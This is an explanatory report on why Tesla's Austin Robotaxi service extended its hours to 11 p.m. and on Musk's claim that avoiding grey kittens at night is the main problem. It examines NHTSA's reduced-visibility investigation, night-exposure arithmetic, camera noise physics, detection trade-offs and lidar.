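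NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD missed common conditions impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's own responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

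Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

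On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The letter doesn't summarise the document, and the title alone is weak evidence of its conclusions. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether a statement by Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions" is accurate.

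Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). On 6 October, Potter described the investigation as still under way. It is separate from NHTSA's inquiry into the Cybercab's certification and from an investigation, opened in October 2025, of traffic violations by Teslas on FSD. The latter covers 2.88 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

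### Darkness, Robotaxis and small animals

The July letter suggests a much looser connection between the investigation and detecting pets at night than Potter's phrase "overlaps directly" implies. The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances, "such as airborne obscurants or light sources", that the car cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote adds that the car may be able to clear darkness with its headlights, as it clears rain with its wipers.

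Plain darkness is therefore outside the investigation's focus, though the wording does not fully exclude it. According to the footnote, headlights only "may" clear darkness, and an animal beside the road can be outside their beam. Glare at night fits the definition more easily because oncoming headlights are also a light source. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. It does not ask for those distances on a clear, dark night, which would matter most for a grey kitten.

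The investigation also leaves out most of the Robotaxi fleet. NHTSA's letter covers cars that Tesla made for sale or lease and that have run FSD Beta or FSD (Supervised), the versions that a human driver must supervise. Tesla's driverless Model Ys in Austin run without that supervision, and the Cybercab is not among the models that NHTSA listed in March. A supervised Bay Area Robotaxi might be covered, depending on whether a company-owned car counts as made for sale or lease.

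The findings could still apply to the driverless cars, which also rely on cameras and may share much of the software. Failing to detect a vehicle in glare or dust is serious for a system that must also detect much smaller animals. Detecting when the cameras' view is poor is also more important in a driverless car, because there is no driver to warn.

Even a perfect degradation detector would not solve the problem of cars hitting kittens, because it only detects when something is impairing the cameras' view. On a clear night with clean lenses, there may be nothing to detect, and the car could drive on normally while a grey animal barely stands out from the road. Fixing the defect that NHTSA alleges would make FSD safer in fog and glare but would not necessarily prevent these collisions.

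Two of NHTSA's requests are more relevant to animal collisions. The agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs that involved. Any detector that reacts to every faint shape will make the car brake for shadows and plastic bags, but one that waits for stronger evidence will miss more real objects. A small animal in the dark is a faint shape, so whether the car detects it depends heavily on how much evidence the detector requires.

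The other request concerns photon counting, Musk's term for feeding the neural network raw light readings from the camera sensor instead of a processed picture. In April 2025 Tesla presented this as a solution to glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla to identify the cars and software versions that have it and to provide the results of any tests in reduced visibility. Tesla's complete answers to both requests were due on 23 September, shortly before it extended the Austin hours. The company can ask the agency to keep parts of its answers confidential.

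## The extension to 11 p.m. in October 2026 and Musk's explanation

Late on Friday 2 October 2026, Tesla's Robotaxi account on X announced that the Austin service was "now available until 11pm". Musk reposted the announcement with an explanation, and *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) quotes his explanation in full. Musk wrote that Robotaxi operating hours had moved from 10pm to 11pm and that "the main thing we're trying to solve" was not running over pets "when they're hard to see at night". He ended, "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark."

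News reports disagree about the day Musk explained the new closing time. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, dated the remark to Friday, but IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026) dated it to Saturday. They can both be right because of the time difference between cities. X gives every post a number that encodes the time of posting, and Musk's works out to 11:27 p.m. on Friday in Austin, about half an hour after the new closing time, when it was already Saturday in New York.

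The change seems to have applied only to Austin. Potter called it a "local bump" after a 10 p.m. cutoff in all of Tesla's live markets, so Dallas and Houston apparently kept the earlier closing time. The difficulty of seeing a grey kitten at night is the same in Austin and Dallas, so it can't explain why only Austin got the extra hour. The reason may be that Tesla had been driving in Austin for ten months longer than in the other two Texas cities, but Musk did not give one.

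### What Musk left out

Musk called pets the main problem, so there may be others. He also didn't explicitly write that pets were the reason for the closing time. He mentioned them right after it, and Lambert and Potter both inferred the connection, which is the natural reading of a comment on a change in hours.

Musk gave no detection rate or test results, such as how often a car stops in time for a cat-sized dummy on an unlit street. He set no condition for extending service to midnight, and he didn't explain what had improved since Tesla cut the hours in August to justify running until 11 p.m. A month earlier, Elluswamy had said that Tesla was waiting for part of v15 before offering round-the-clock service. Musk did not mention v15, so it's unclear whether that part is meant to help the cars see animals. In a reply the next day, he argued that cameras can see very well in the dark if the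 AI works from a "photon count", but he gave no figures to support this.

The most important omission from Musk's post is people. The post contains no evidence for or against Tesla's cars already handling pedestrians, cyclists and fallen branches at night, though a reader could easily infer that they do if kittens are the main remaining problem. A person in dark clothes on an unlit road is also hard for a camera to distinguish from the background. People are easier to detect than kittens because they are much larger, but failing to detect a person has far worse consequences.

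### What the headlines made of it

Several outlets went further than Musk had. Lambert's headline described the service as "not running at night", and PCWPlus' *Elon Musk szerint a robotaxija már mindent tud* reported in Hungarian that camera limits made night operation impossible for now. Both descriptions are wrong, because even under the old closing time the cars carried riders for more than two hours after dark in early October.

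Tangermann wrote in his headline that the cars "Can't Be Trusted at Night", a judgement Musk did not make. Popa's headline, that the cars "cannot reliably see pets", is closer to what he said. If Tesla holds back its hours because of pets, it presumably thinks the cars miss too many of them, but Musk gave no figure for how many is too many. The French site Developpez.com, in *Elon Musk reconnaît que les robotaxis de Tesla ont un problème*, put "problem with cats" in quotation marks, although the phrase does not appear in his post. IT之家's headline, about Tesla working on recognising pets at night, was closer to the post.

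Popa also linked the remark to a European Union vote, expected on 6 October, on Tesla's supervised system, which uses the same cameras. The committee held no vote that day. In September, Loupia (2026) had reported in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* that the committee planned only 25 minutes of discussion. Its next meeting is on 15 December, and approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing 65% of the bloc's population, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

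### The sunset objection

Electrek raised the strongest objection to Musk's explanation, and Tangermann repeated it. In early October the sun sets in Austin just after 7 p.m., so 11 p.m. is no darker than 10 p.m. If the cars can see well enough to drive at 9:30, poor light can't be the reason for taking them off the road at 10. Tangermann also questioned whether Musk was being honest about his reasons.

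Sunset and twilight times in Austin support Electrek. On 2 October the sun set at about 7:15 p.m. Civil twilight, when the sky is still bright enough to make out objects without lamps, ended at about 7:40. By about 8:35 the sun was 18 degrees below the horizon, too low to add noticeable light to the sky. The cars were therefore driving in full night for almost an hour and a half before the old closing time. Moonlight varies from night to night, but it isn't tied to a particular hour.

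The table below shows how long the Austin service runs after dark under each closing time, counting from the end of civil twilight. It compares 22 June, the date the service opened in 2025, with 2 October.

| Closing time | Evening darkness, 22 June | Evening darkness, 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | 55 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 11 p.m. | 1 hour 55 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Midnight | 2 hours 55 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |
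| 2 a.m. | 4 hours 55 minutes | 6 hours 20 minutes |

If Tesla kept its 6 a.m. opening, the cars were also carrying riders in the dark for about an hour each morning in early October, when it doesn't begin to get properly light in Austin until about 7 a.m. In late June it is already getting light at 6.

Lambert and Popa both pointed out that the service still ran for fewer hours a day than at launch. But a car that stopped at 11 p.m. on 2 October had driven through about 25 minutes more evening darkness than one that stopped at midnight on launch day, and it had probably done so without an employee on board. Closing time is a poor measure of how much night driving Tesla allows, because it gets dark much earlier in October than in June.

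The objection rules out the idea that the cars see well enough until 10 p.m. but not afterwards. Musk could still have meant the weaker claim that every mile in the dark carries a small risk to animals, and that Tesla wants to limit those miles until the risk is lower. Any particular closing time would then be somewhat arbitrary, and an extra hour would matter even though it's no darker than the one before.

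### Whether later hours are more dangerous

Another possible reply to Electrek is that late hours differ from early ones in ways other than sunlight. At least three such differences could matter, but none explains much about the hour between 10 and 11 p.m.

- Other light. Traffic thins out as the night goes on and some shops switch off their signs, so a car depends more on its own headlights. An animal outside the beam then gets less light from anything else. But street lamps generally stay on, and fewer oncoming headlights also means less glare, which helps a camera. The difference is probably small at 10:30 p.m. and larger at 3 a.m.
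- Roaming animals. Cats tend to be most active around dusk and dawn. In October the service already covered both, so this would be a better argument for a break at 7 p.m. than for closing at 10. Quiet streets might draw more animals onto the road later on, but that would need counts by hour.
- Drunk pedestrians. Austin's bars can serve until 2 a.m., and people who have been drinking may step into the road without looking. This is a good reason for caution late at night, especially at weekends. It's a different reason from the one Musk gave, though, and it doesn't explain why Tesla would close at 10 on a Tuesday.

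The Waymo collisions with animals are weak evidence that driving is riskier after 11 p.m. than earlier in the night. The two night-time cases in Austin and the death of KitKat in San Francisco all happened after 11 p.m., but about 8 of the 11 dark hours at that time of year also come after 11 p.m. If collisions were equally likely in every dark hour, all three would fall after 11 p.m. nearly 40% of the time. Accounting for Waymo's mileage in each hour could raise or lower that figure.

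### More night miles at the same risk

The best reply to Electrek is that even if the risk per mile is no higher in the later hours, the expected number of encounters with animals grows in proportion to the miles driven in the dark.

Suppose that 100 cars are working in Austin and that each covers 10 miles an hour on average, including waiting time. The fleet then drives 1,000 miles in each hour of darkness. Suppose also that a hard-to-see animal gets in a car's way once every 20,000 dark miles, whatever the time of night. These figures are illustrative. With the October darkness and a 6 a.m. opening, a 30-day month would look like this:

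| Closing time | Dark hours a day | Dark miles a month | Expected encounters a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | 3 hours 20 minutes | 100,000 | 5 |
| 11 p.m. | 4 hours 20 minutes | 130,000 | 6.5 |
| 2 a.m. | 7 hours 20 minutes | 220,000 | 11 |
| Open all night | 11 hours 20 minutes | 340,000 | 17 |

The extra hour raises the number of encounters with animals by 30%, and running all night more than triples it. If the cars hit one in ten of the animals they encountered, they would have a collision every two months with a 10 p.m. closing time and about every two and a half weeks if they ran all night. A company could reasonably accept the first rate and not the second, even though every hour is equally risky.

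Adding cars increases the number of encounters, as adding hours does. Doubling this fleet to 200 and still closing at 10 p.m. would give 10 encounters a month, a much bigger increase than from the extra hour. Popa put the Austin fleet at only about 17 cars in August. On the same assumptions, that fleet would have less than one encounter a month if it closed at 10 p.m. So if Tesla was using its closing time to limit night miles, the right closing time depended heavily on how many cars it had.

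Limiting night miles might help explain the August cut. In early August, moving the closing time from 2 a.m. to 10 p.m. reduced the dark part of the service day from about 5 hours 40 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes. Tesla could then have run more than three times as many driverless cars without adding any night miles, and the number of unsupervised cars in Texas did rise sharply that month. However, Musk has not described the closing time as a way to limit night miles. The same reasoning would also apply to any night hazard, including drunk pedestrians, so it is consistent with his explanation but is not evidence that pets in particular were the reason.

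Tesla had added night driving in steps before. When its unsupervised cars in Austin began working in the evening in May 2026, Teslarati, a news site that follows the company closely, predicted, without supporting figures, that software updates "informed by nighttime data" would quickly make the service more reliable and allow longer trips.

Tesla learns slowly from night driving if it relies on the Austin fleet alone. With five encounters with kittens in a month, all avoided, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because a system that failed that often would avoid five in a row about one time in twenty. Tesla could therefore have learned very little about kittens from a month of evenings without a failure. It would have needed other evidence, such as tests with dummies, simulations or recordings from customers' cars. Musk did not say whether Tesla had any.

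### Demand, staffing and publicity

Low demand is the least supported of the other explanations. Tesla kept the service open until 2 a.m. for most of a year, and Popa reported that Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars run around the clock. Waymo evidently finds night rides worth offering, though it can spread the cost over more riders. Neither fact shows how many people in Austin wanted a Tesla ride at 10:30 p.m. Tesla could settle this by counting the ride requests in its app by hour, including those made after closing.

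Staffing is a slightly better-supported explanation. It would be consistent with Taneja's July remark about operational kinks. Shortages of support staff or field crews would naturally vary by city, which would fit an extension in Austin alone. Staffing would also fit an extension of only one hour, since keeping an evening shift on for another hour is easier than hiring a night shift. But this is mostly guesswork about how Tesla organises its shifts.

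There is better evidence that Tesla had reason to fear bad publicity. The Texas Tribune (2026) cited a February Pew Research Center survey in which seven in ten US adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with riding in a driverless car. IT之家 reported that many neighbourhood residents posted tributes to KitKat after a Waymo killed him. Musk had also cited safety when he delayed the original launch date in June 2025, saying that Tesla was "being super paranoid about safety" (quoted in Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin*, 2025).

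Public reaction may also be the main consequence Tesla would face for killing a pet, since Texas regulators would be unlikely to act. Concern about publicity would then be part of Musk's explanation rather than an alternative to it, because a company worried about headlines has a particular reason to avoid hitting kittens.

None of this shows that Tesla chose a closing time of 10 or 11 because it feared publicity, and Musk's behaviour is some evidence against it. Tesla had cut the hours in August without giving a reason, and it could have extended them in October without explanation too. But Musk volunteered that the cars might have trouble seeing kittens, and within three days there was a headline that they couldn't be trusted at night.

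## Why a small grey animal on a dark road is hard for a camera to detect

A self-driving car has to detect an animal while there is still room to stop. Stopping takes about 17 metres at 30 mph and 35 metres at 45 mph. A kitten 35 metres away on a dark road covers few pixels, and random variation in the light reaching them can hide the small difference between grey fur and grey tarmac. The camera has a much better view at 17 metres, so detecting the kitten in time is much easier at 30 mph than at 45 mph.

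### Light and contrast

At night, the animal and the road reflect some of the light from headlights and street lamps towards the camera's lens. Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the background's brightness. If the tarmac reflects 100 units of light to the lens and the animal reflects 110, the contrast is 0.1. Doubling the light would raise those figures to 200 and 220, but the contrast would still be 0.1.

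A grey animal can still stand out against a grey road, depending on the lighting. Headlights sit less than a metre above the road, so their light hits the tarmac at a shallow angle and most of it continues away from the car. An animal's side faces the headlights and reflects more light back, so in headlights alone a kitten of the same shade as the road would often look brighter than the road. A street lamp has the opposite effect because it shines down on the tarmac more than on the animal's side. Where headlights and street lamps both light the scene, the two effects can cancel out, making the animal nearly invisible. Potter's example of a grey animal under weak street lighting is therefore probably harder to detect than the same animal on a road with no street lamps.

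According to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, headlights help most with things that reflect light strongly, such as road signs, lane lines and the tail lights of other cars. Pedestrians in dark clothes and debris on the road are harder to notice, and so is a grey cat. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers and put little light beyond the kerb, so an animal on the sidewalk may get almost no light from the car until it steps out.

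### Stopping distance and pixels

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before braking plus the distance it covers while braking, or *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) covers 4 metres before braking and 13 metres while braking.

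A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 33 metres to stop from the same speed. A computer reacts faster, so it can detect the kitten at half that distance and still stop. If it detects the kitten only 10 metres ahead, the car will still be doing about 22 mph when it reaches the kitten.

The number of pixels the kitten fills depends partly on the camera's resolution. Electrek lists the cameras in AI4, Tesla's successor to Hardware 3, at about 2896 × 1876 pixels, up from 1280 × 960. The Robotaxis presumably carry AI4 or something newer. In Tesla North's *First Look*, only the front camera's clips had the higher resolution. The side and rear clips had half as many pixels in each direction, which matters for an animal that approaches from the side, although recorded clips may be smaller than the images the driving software uses.

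The number of pixels on the animal also depends on the lens's field of view. The table uses two illustrative lenses, one covering 50 degrees and a wide-angle one covering 120, with the 2896 pixels spread evenly across each field of view.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Angle spanned by a kitten 15 cm high | Height in pixels, 50-degree lens | Height in pixels, 120-degree lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
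| 20 mph | 8.4 m | 1.0° | 59 | 25 |
| 30 mph | 17 m | 0.5° | 29 | 12 |
| 45 mph | 35 m | 0.25° | 14 | 6 |

On Hardware 3, the kitten at 35 metres would be six pixels high through the narrower lens and three through the wider one. Neural networks often process a reduced copy of the image to save computing time, and if Tesla's does, all of these pixel counts would be lower. Even so, resolution is probably not the main obstacle at city speeds, since 29 pixels are plenty to show a cat in daylight.

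### Photon noise

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so the number a pixel catches varies from one exposure to the next. This variation, called photon noise or shot noise, is typically the square root of the average count, or about 10 photons when the average is 100. If a kitten is 10% brighter than the road (a contrast of 0.1), a pixel on the kitten catches 110 photons on average when a pixel on the road catches 100, so the difference is only as large as the noise. In dimmer light, when the road pixel averages 10 photons, the difference is one photon and the noise is about three.

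Software can improve on this by adding up all the pixels that the animal covers. The difference then grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the noise grows only with its square root. The camera's electronics add a further error, called read noise, each time they read out a pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the real difference compared with the random variation, is then roughly

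*C* × *N* × √*n* ÷ √(*N* + σ²)

where *C* is the contrast, *N* the number of photons per pixel, *n* the number of pixels on the animal and σ the read noise.

*Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) put the read noise of a high-end camera with pixels 3.5 microns wide at more than 2 electrons, so σ² = 4 is fair for a good sensor. A kitten 15 cm high and 25 cm long, side-on at 35 metres, covers nearly 60 pixels through the wide-angle lens. The table rounds that down to 50 and keeps the contrast at 0.1. These inputs are illustrative and were deliberately chosen to make detection hard.

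| Photons per pixel | Comparable light | Signal-to-noise ratio, σ² = 4 | Signal-to-noise ratio, no read noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | An ordinary photograph | 22.3 | 22.4 |
| 100 | | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | Moonlight | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | Starlight | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The comparisons with moonlight and starlight come from *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021). They are only a guide, because the number of photons also depends on exposure time and sensor size. On a street lit to 10 lux, a camera with an f/2 lens, 3-micron pixels and an exposure of a sixtieth of a second would collect, by a rough estimate, 10 to 40 photons per pixel. A Robotaxi's cameras may therefore be operating in the range where the signal-to-noise ratio falls quickly, even on an ordinary lit street.

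The kitten covers nearly six times as many pixels through the 50-degree lens, which raises the ratio at 10 photons from 1.9 to about 4.5 if each pixel still catches as much light.

A person is much easier to detect. Someone 1.7 metres tall and 40 cm wide covers about 18 times the kitten's area, and at 10 photons per pixel and the same contrast, the ratio through the wide-angle lens is about 8. This partly supports Musk's ranking of pets as the main remaining problem, but it doesn't show that Tesla has solved the problem of pedestrians. Roughly 75% of deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users occur in darkness, according to a figure cited in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026).

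Regulators have so far concentrated on people too. From 2029, a federal rule will require emergency braking in new cars to work in ambient light below 0.2 lux and to avoid a pedestrian at 60 km/h, according to *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). The paper also says that current systems, which combine a camera with radar, work well in light above 500 lux but fail at night. The researchers were developing a thermal camera to fix this, so they had a reason to emphasize the failure. The rule covers only vehicles and pedestrians, so a car could pass its tests without being able to detect a cat.

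### What helps and what it costs

Getting closer helps the camera most. Headlight illumination falls with the square of distance, so a kitten at 17 metres gets about four times as much light as one at 35 metres, and it also covers about four times as many pixels. A ratio of 1.9 at 35 metres rises to about 9 at 17 metres.

A car doing 30 mph can still stop from there. On these numbers, it is physically possible for a camera to detect even a low-contrast kitten in time at city speeds, as long as the animal is in the headlights. If a Robotaxi missed one at 30 mph, the cause would more likely be the software or something blocking the view. At 45 mph there may be too little light. Tesla could therefore reduce the problem without new hardware by driving more slowly on dark streets, though trips would take longer.

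Other aids have costs of their own.

- Brighter headlights. High beams supply more photons, but they dazzle oncoming drivers and leave the contrast between fur and road much as it was.
- Reflective eyes. Cats and dogs have a layer behind the retina that sends light back towards its source, so their eyes shine in headlights. At 35 metres a shining eye is only about a pixel wide, and the animal has to be looking towards the car. Broken glass can look much the same.
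- Shadows. An animal in the headlights casts a long shadow on the road behind it. A camera at the top of the windscreen sits higher than the lamps and can see part of that shadow, which may stand out better than the fur does. Street lighting weakens it.
- Motion. A moving animal is easier to pick out than a still one. The car is also moving, however, so the whole picture shifts, and software has to separate the animal's movement from that shift. A kitten crouching in the road provides no movement to find.
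- Longer exposure. Ten times the exposure collects ten times the photons, which raises the ratio from 1.9 to 6.9. But a kitten 17 metres away that runs across the road at 3 metres per second moves 10 cm in a thirtieth of a second. Through the 50-degree lens that smears it across about 20 pixels, when it is only 29 pixels high.
- Combining frames. Ten short exposures of 10 photons each raise the ratio to about 6 with less blur, if the software can line up the animal from one frame to the next. At 30 frames a second this takes a third of a second, in which a car at 45 mph covers almost 7 metres.

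### Learning to recognise a rare object

A high signal-to-noise ratio only lets the system detect that one patch of road is a different grey from the rest. The neural network still has to distinguish a kitten from a tarmac repair or a plastic bag, which it learns to do from labelled examples.

Labelled training images of dark scenes are scarce. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling* attributes the lack of large low-light datasets to the labour of labelling them. A more basic problem is that people can't label an animal they can't see. The paper's method avoids this by pairing an ordinary camera with a thermal one, detecting people in the thermal image and copying the labels to the ordinary image. The method is designed for people, but it could work for cats because they are warm too. Only the cars that collect the training data would need the thermal camera.

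Tesla can also collect training data from its customers' cars. Miller describes what Andrej Karpathy, then the company's senior director of AI, called its "data engine" in 2019. Tesla looks for situations that its system handles badly, collects similar ones from the fleet and retrains the network on them. This works less well for an animal that the car never detected, because nothing marks the clip as a failure unless the driver brakes or swerves. Once Tesla has such a clip, though, it can work backwards from a frame where a kitten is obvious at 10 metres and label the faint smudge at 35 metres as the same animal.

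Researchers have paid little attention to small animals. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025), a literature review combined with an ethnographic study, counts three works (9%) that cover small or unusual species, such as hedgehogs. In the ethnographic part, a Tesla's display showed a deer variously as a small bird, a large cat and a pedestrian. This is weak evidence about avoidance, because the display may simplify the software's output and a car can still brake for a deer it has misidentified. The review also mentions a Waymo that killed a small dog its system had detected.

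FSD can also miss large objects at night. InsideEVs described a video posted on 21 August 2026 in which a Tesla on FSD did not slow for a fallen tree across a dark road. The driver stopped the car manually, then tried the same spot three more times, and FSD failed each time. Photon noise differs from one frame to the next, so a miss that repeats four times points to a more lasting cause, such as a gap in the training data or very low contrast in the scene. One driver's video can't establish how common this is. The article also concerns FSD Lite, Tesla's version for Hardware 3, which has much less computing power than AI4.

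Parked cars can hide an animal until the last moment, as in Waymo's two Austin collisions, and a 15 cm median kerb can hide a kitten standing right behind it. A cat running at 5 metres per second from between parked cars two metres from the Robotaxi's path reaches that path in 0.4 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels more than 5 metres in that time, so no amount of training on dark images would let it stop for a cat that appeared just ahead.

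### Missed animals and false braking

A detector treats a faint patch as a real object only if the evidence for it exceeds a set threshold. *Detector Development for the European XFEL* (2012), a paper on X-ray cameras, tabulates how often noise alone would cross such a threshold. The chance is about 1 in 735 if the threshold is three times the noise, and about 3 in 10 million if it is five times.

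Those small chances add up in video. An AI4 front image contains about 109,000 patches of 50 pixels, which is more than 3 million patches a second at 30 frames a second. With the threshold at three times the noise, software that tested every patch would raise about 4,400 false alarms a second. At five times the noise, it would raise about one a second, but it would also miss more real animals. At that stricter threshold, it would detect a kitten with a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.9 in 97% of frames and one with a ratio of 1.9 in about one frame in a thousand.

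A neural network does much better than this simple test because it can ignore the sky, look for the shape of an animal and check that the patch persists over several frames. But tuning it to miss fewer animals still causes more false alarms, and because animals are rare, the false alarms can far outnumber them. If a car met a hard-to-see animal once every 20,000 miles in the dark and braked for nothing once every 200 miles, it would make 100 needless stops for each animal, and any of those stops could cause a rear-end collision.

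Tesla's cars sometimes brake when nothing is in the way. Tesla warns Cybertruck owners in its manual that cruise control may slow the vehicle for objects that "do not exist". Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi’s biggest challenge seems to be this one thing* (2025) includes a rider's clip of a Robotaxi braking without cause in the first days of the Austin service.

However, the car could slow from 30 to 20 mph whenever it had weak evidence of an object, rather than making an emergency stop or doing nothing. This would cut its stopping distance from 17 metres to 8.4, and a false alarm would delay the passengers by only a few seconds.

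### Musk's claim about photon counting

Musk's claim that cameras can "see very well in the dark" depends on photon counting, his term for giving the neural network raw sensor readings. Normally, an image signal processor turns a camera sensor's readings into a picture for people to look at. On a 2025 earnings call quoted by Teslarati, Musk said that this processing washes out a picture taken into the sun, and that Tesla uses the "direct photon count" instead.

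Photon counting has a stricter meaning in physics, where it refers to detecting individual photons. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) reports experiments with a laboratory camera that can do this, with read noise below 0.3 electrons. Musk's description concerns what happens to the readings after they leave the sensor, and does not suggest that Tesla's cars carry such cameras.

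Raw sensor readings can preserve differences in brightness that image processing removes. Suppose a sensor reports brightness on a scale from 0 to 4,095, and the road reads 90 and the kitten 99. If a processor scales these readings evenly down to the 256 levels of an ordinary picture, both become 6, and the kitten can't be distinguished from the road. Most processors brighten the dark parts of a picture first, and with a typical brightening curve the two readings become 45 and 47, so the difference survives. How much Tesla gains from raw data therefore depends on how much detail its previous processing lost.

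Research suggests that raw images improve detection in low light, but does not show that they solve the problem. *Dark-ISP* (2025) replaced the standard processing with a small trainable module that adapts raw data for an object detector, and outperformed existing methods on three datasets of raw low-light images. *ILLRAW* (2026) also finds clear benefits from raw images in low light and in scenes with extreme brightness differences, but notes that earlier detectors for raw images often performed poorly because their designs did not suit the data. According to *RAWild* (2026), researchers found in 2017 that skipping most of the processing saved power but left a network's accuracy about the same. Tesla has a far larger network and much more driving video than the systems in these studies, so its gain could be quite different.

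The noise in the table above is also present in raw data. *Photon-Starved Scene Inference using Single Photon Cameras* (2021) explains that read noise arises when the sensor converts its electrical signal into a number. This happens before the image signal processor receives anything, so Tesla would need a different sensor to eliminate read noise. Even a perfect sensor would raise the ratio at 10 photons per pixel only from 1.9 to 2.2, about the same gain as from 30% more light, because photon noise comes from the light itself and would remain. *Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) makes the same point about an ideal sensor with no read noise. If the kitten and the road send equal amounts of the same light to the lens, the raw readings contain no difference between them to preserve.

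Software can still do a lot with noisy readings. *Physics-based Noise Modeling* reports that its method lets a conventional camera work with between a tenth and a hundredth of the photons it would otherwise need. Such methods work partly by learning what scenes usually look like and using that to fill in what the light leaves uncertain. This is useful for restoring photographs but riskier for finding a kitten, because roads are usually empty and the software may fill in bare road where the animal is.

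Brightening a picture before analysing it, which *WTEFNet* (2025) describes as the most common approach in low-light detection, can make detection less accurate. In *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026), Eje, Kolade and colleagues tested four object detectors on road scenes with degraded lighting and weather. Applying the same enhancement network to every picture reduced accuracy at dusk by 16.1% to 30.7%, depending on the detector. Measuring each picture's brightness and enhancing only the dark ones recovered most of the loss. The study covered road anomalies, not animals, and ran the system on a small, cheap computer, so the percentages don't apply to a Robotaxi. The result does suggest that Tesla needs to test its software separately at dusk, under street lamps and on unlit roads, because a change that helps in one condition may hurt in another.

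Musk's claim is therefore plausible for a kitten in the headlights at 30 mph, but much less plausible for one at 45 mph or outside the beam. Karpathy argued in 2019 that people drive with only their eyes and a brain, so a car can too. Miller answers that human eyes have special cells for low light, which cameras lack. We can't conclude much about kittens from either argument, because people also run over cats at night.

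### What Tesla tells its customers

Tesla is more cautious in its manuals than Musk was in his reply. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the Model Y manual, warns that low visibility, including low light, "can significantly degrade performance" and that the system may not always detect animals on the road or react to them properly. The page makes no exception for cars that use photon counting.

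IT之家 cited a similar warning that unlit or poorly lit roads limit the cameras' ability to provide accurate visual information. The warning appeared directly after a description of how the Cybercab perceives the road, but IT之家 did not specify which vehicle's manual it was citing. If it was the Cybercab's, Tesla has warned of this limit for a car in the Robotaxi fleet, and not only for cars with a driver who can take over.

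Manufacturers have legal reasons to warn about anything that might go wrong, and the Model Y page uses almost the same words about pedestrians and cyclists as about animals. The warnings are good evidence that Tesla regards darkness as a limitation, but they contain no failure rates and don't distinguish a dim street from a completely dark one.

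## What lidar, radar and thermal cameras would add, and Tesla's case against them

A camera struggles to pick out a grey kitten on grey tarmac. Lidar measures distance, so the kitten's colour matters little, and a thermal camera measures heat. Either would make a small animal on a dark road easier to detect. Radar would help less. Tesla argues that lidar and radar add cost and confusion without making a car safer.

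### How lidar detects a small animal

A lidar calculates distance as *d* = *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light (about 300 million metres per second) and *t* is the time between the laser pulse and its echo. The formula divides by two because the pulse travels to the object and back.

Lidar needs no outside light, and street lamps and headlights barely affect it. A filter in front of the detector blocks most wavelengths other than the laser's, and the detector only has to record for a few microseconds after each pulse. Lambert wrote that lidar works the same at midnight as at noon. It may work slightly better at midnight, because sunlight adds noise.

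The number of echoes from an animal depends on how closely the lidar spaces its pulses. If the pulses are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, they land about 6 cm apart at 35 metres. Two or three rows of about five pulses then hit an animal 15 cm high and 30 cm long, so each sweep of the scene returns ten echoes or slightly more. The table shows how the average changes with distance.

| Distance | Car's speed if this is its stopping distance | Gap between points | Average points on the animal per sweep |
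|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 m | 20 mph | 1.5 cm | 209 |
| 17 m | 30 mph | 3.0 cm | 51 |
| 35 m | 45 mph | 6.1 cm | 12 |
| 60 m | | 10.5 cm | 4 |

Many lidars scan the scene ten times a second. A car travelling at 30 mph takes 1.3 seconds to get from 35 metres away to 17, so its lidar would collect more than 300 points on the animal before the car had to start braking. At 45 mph, the car would have to react to the first dozen points.

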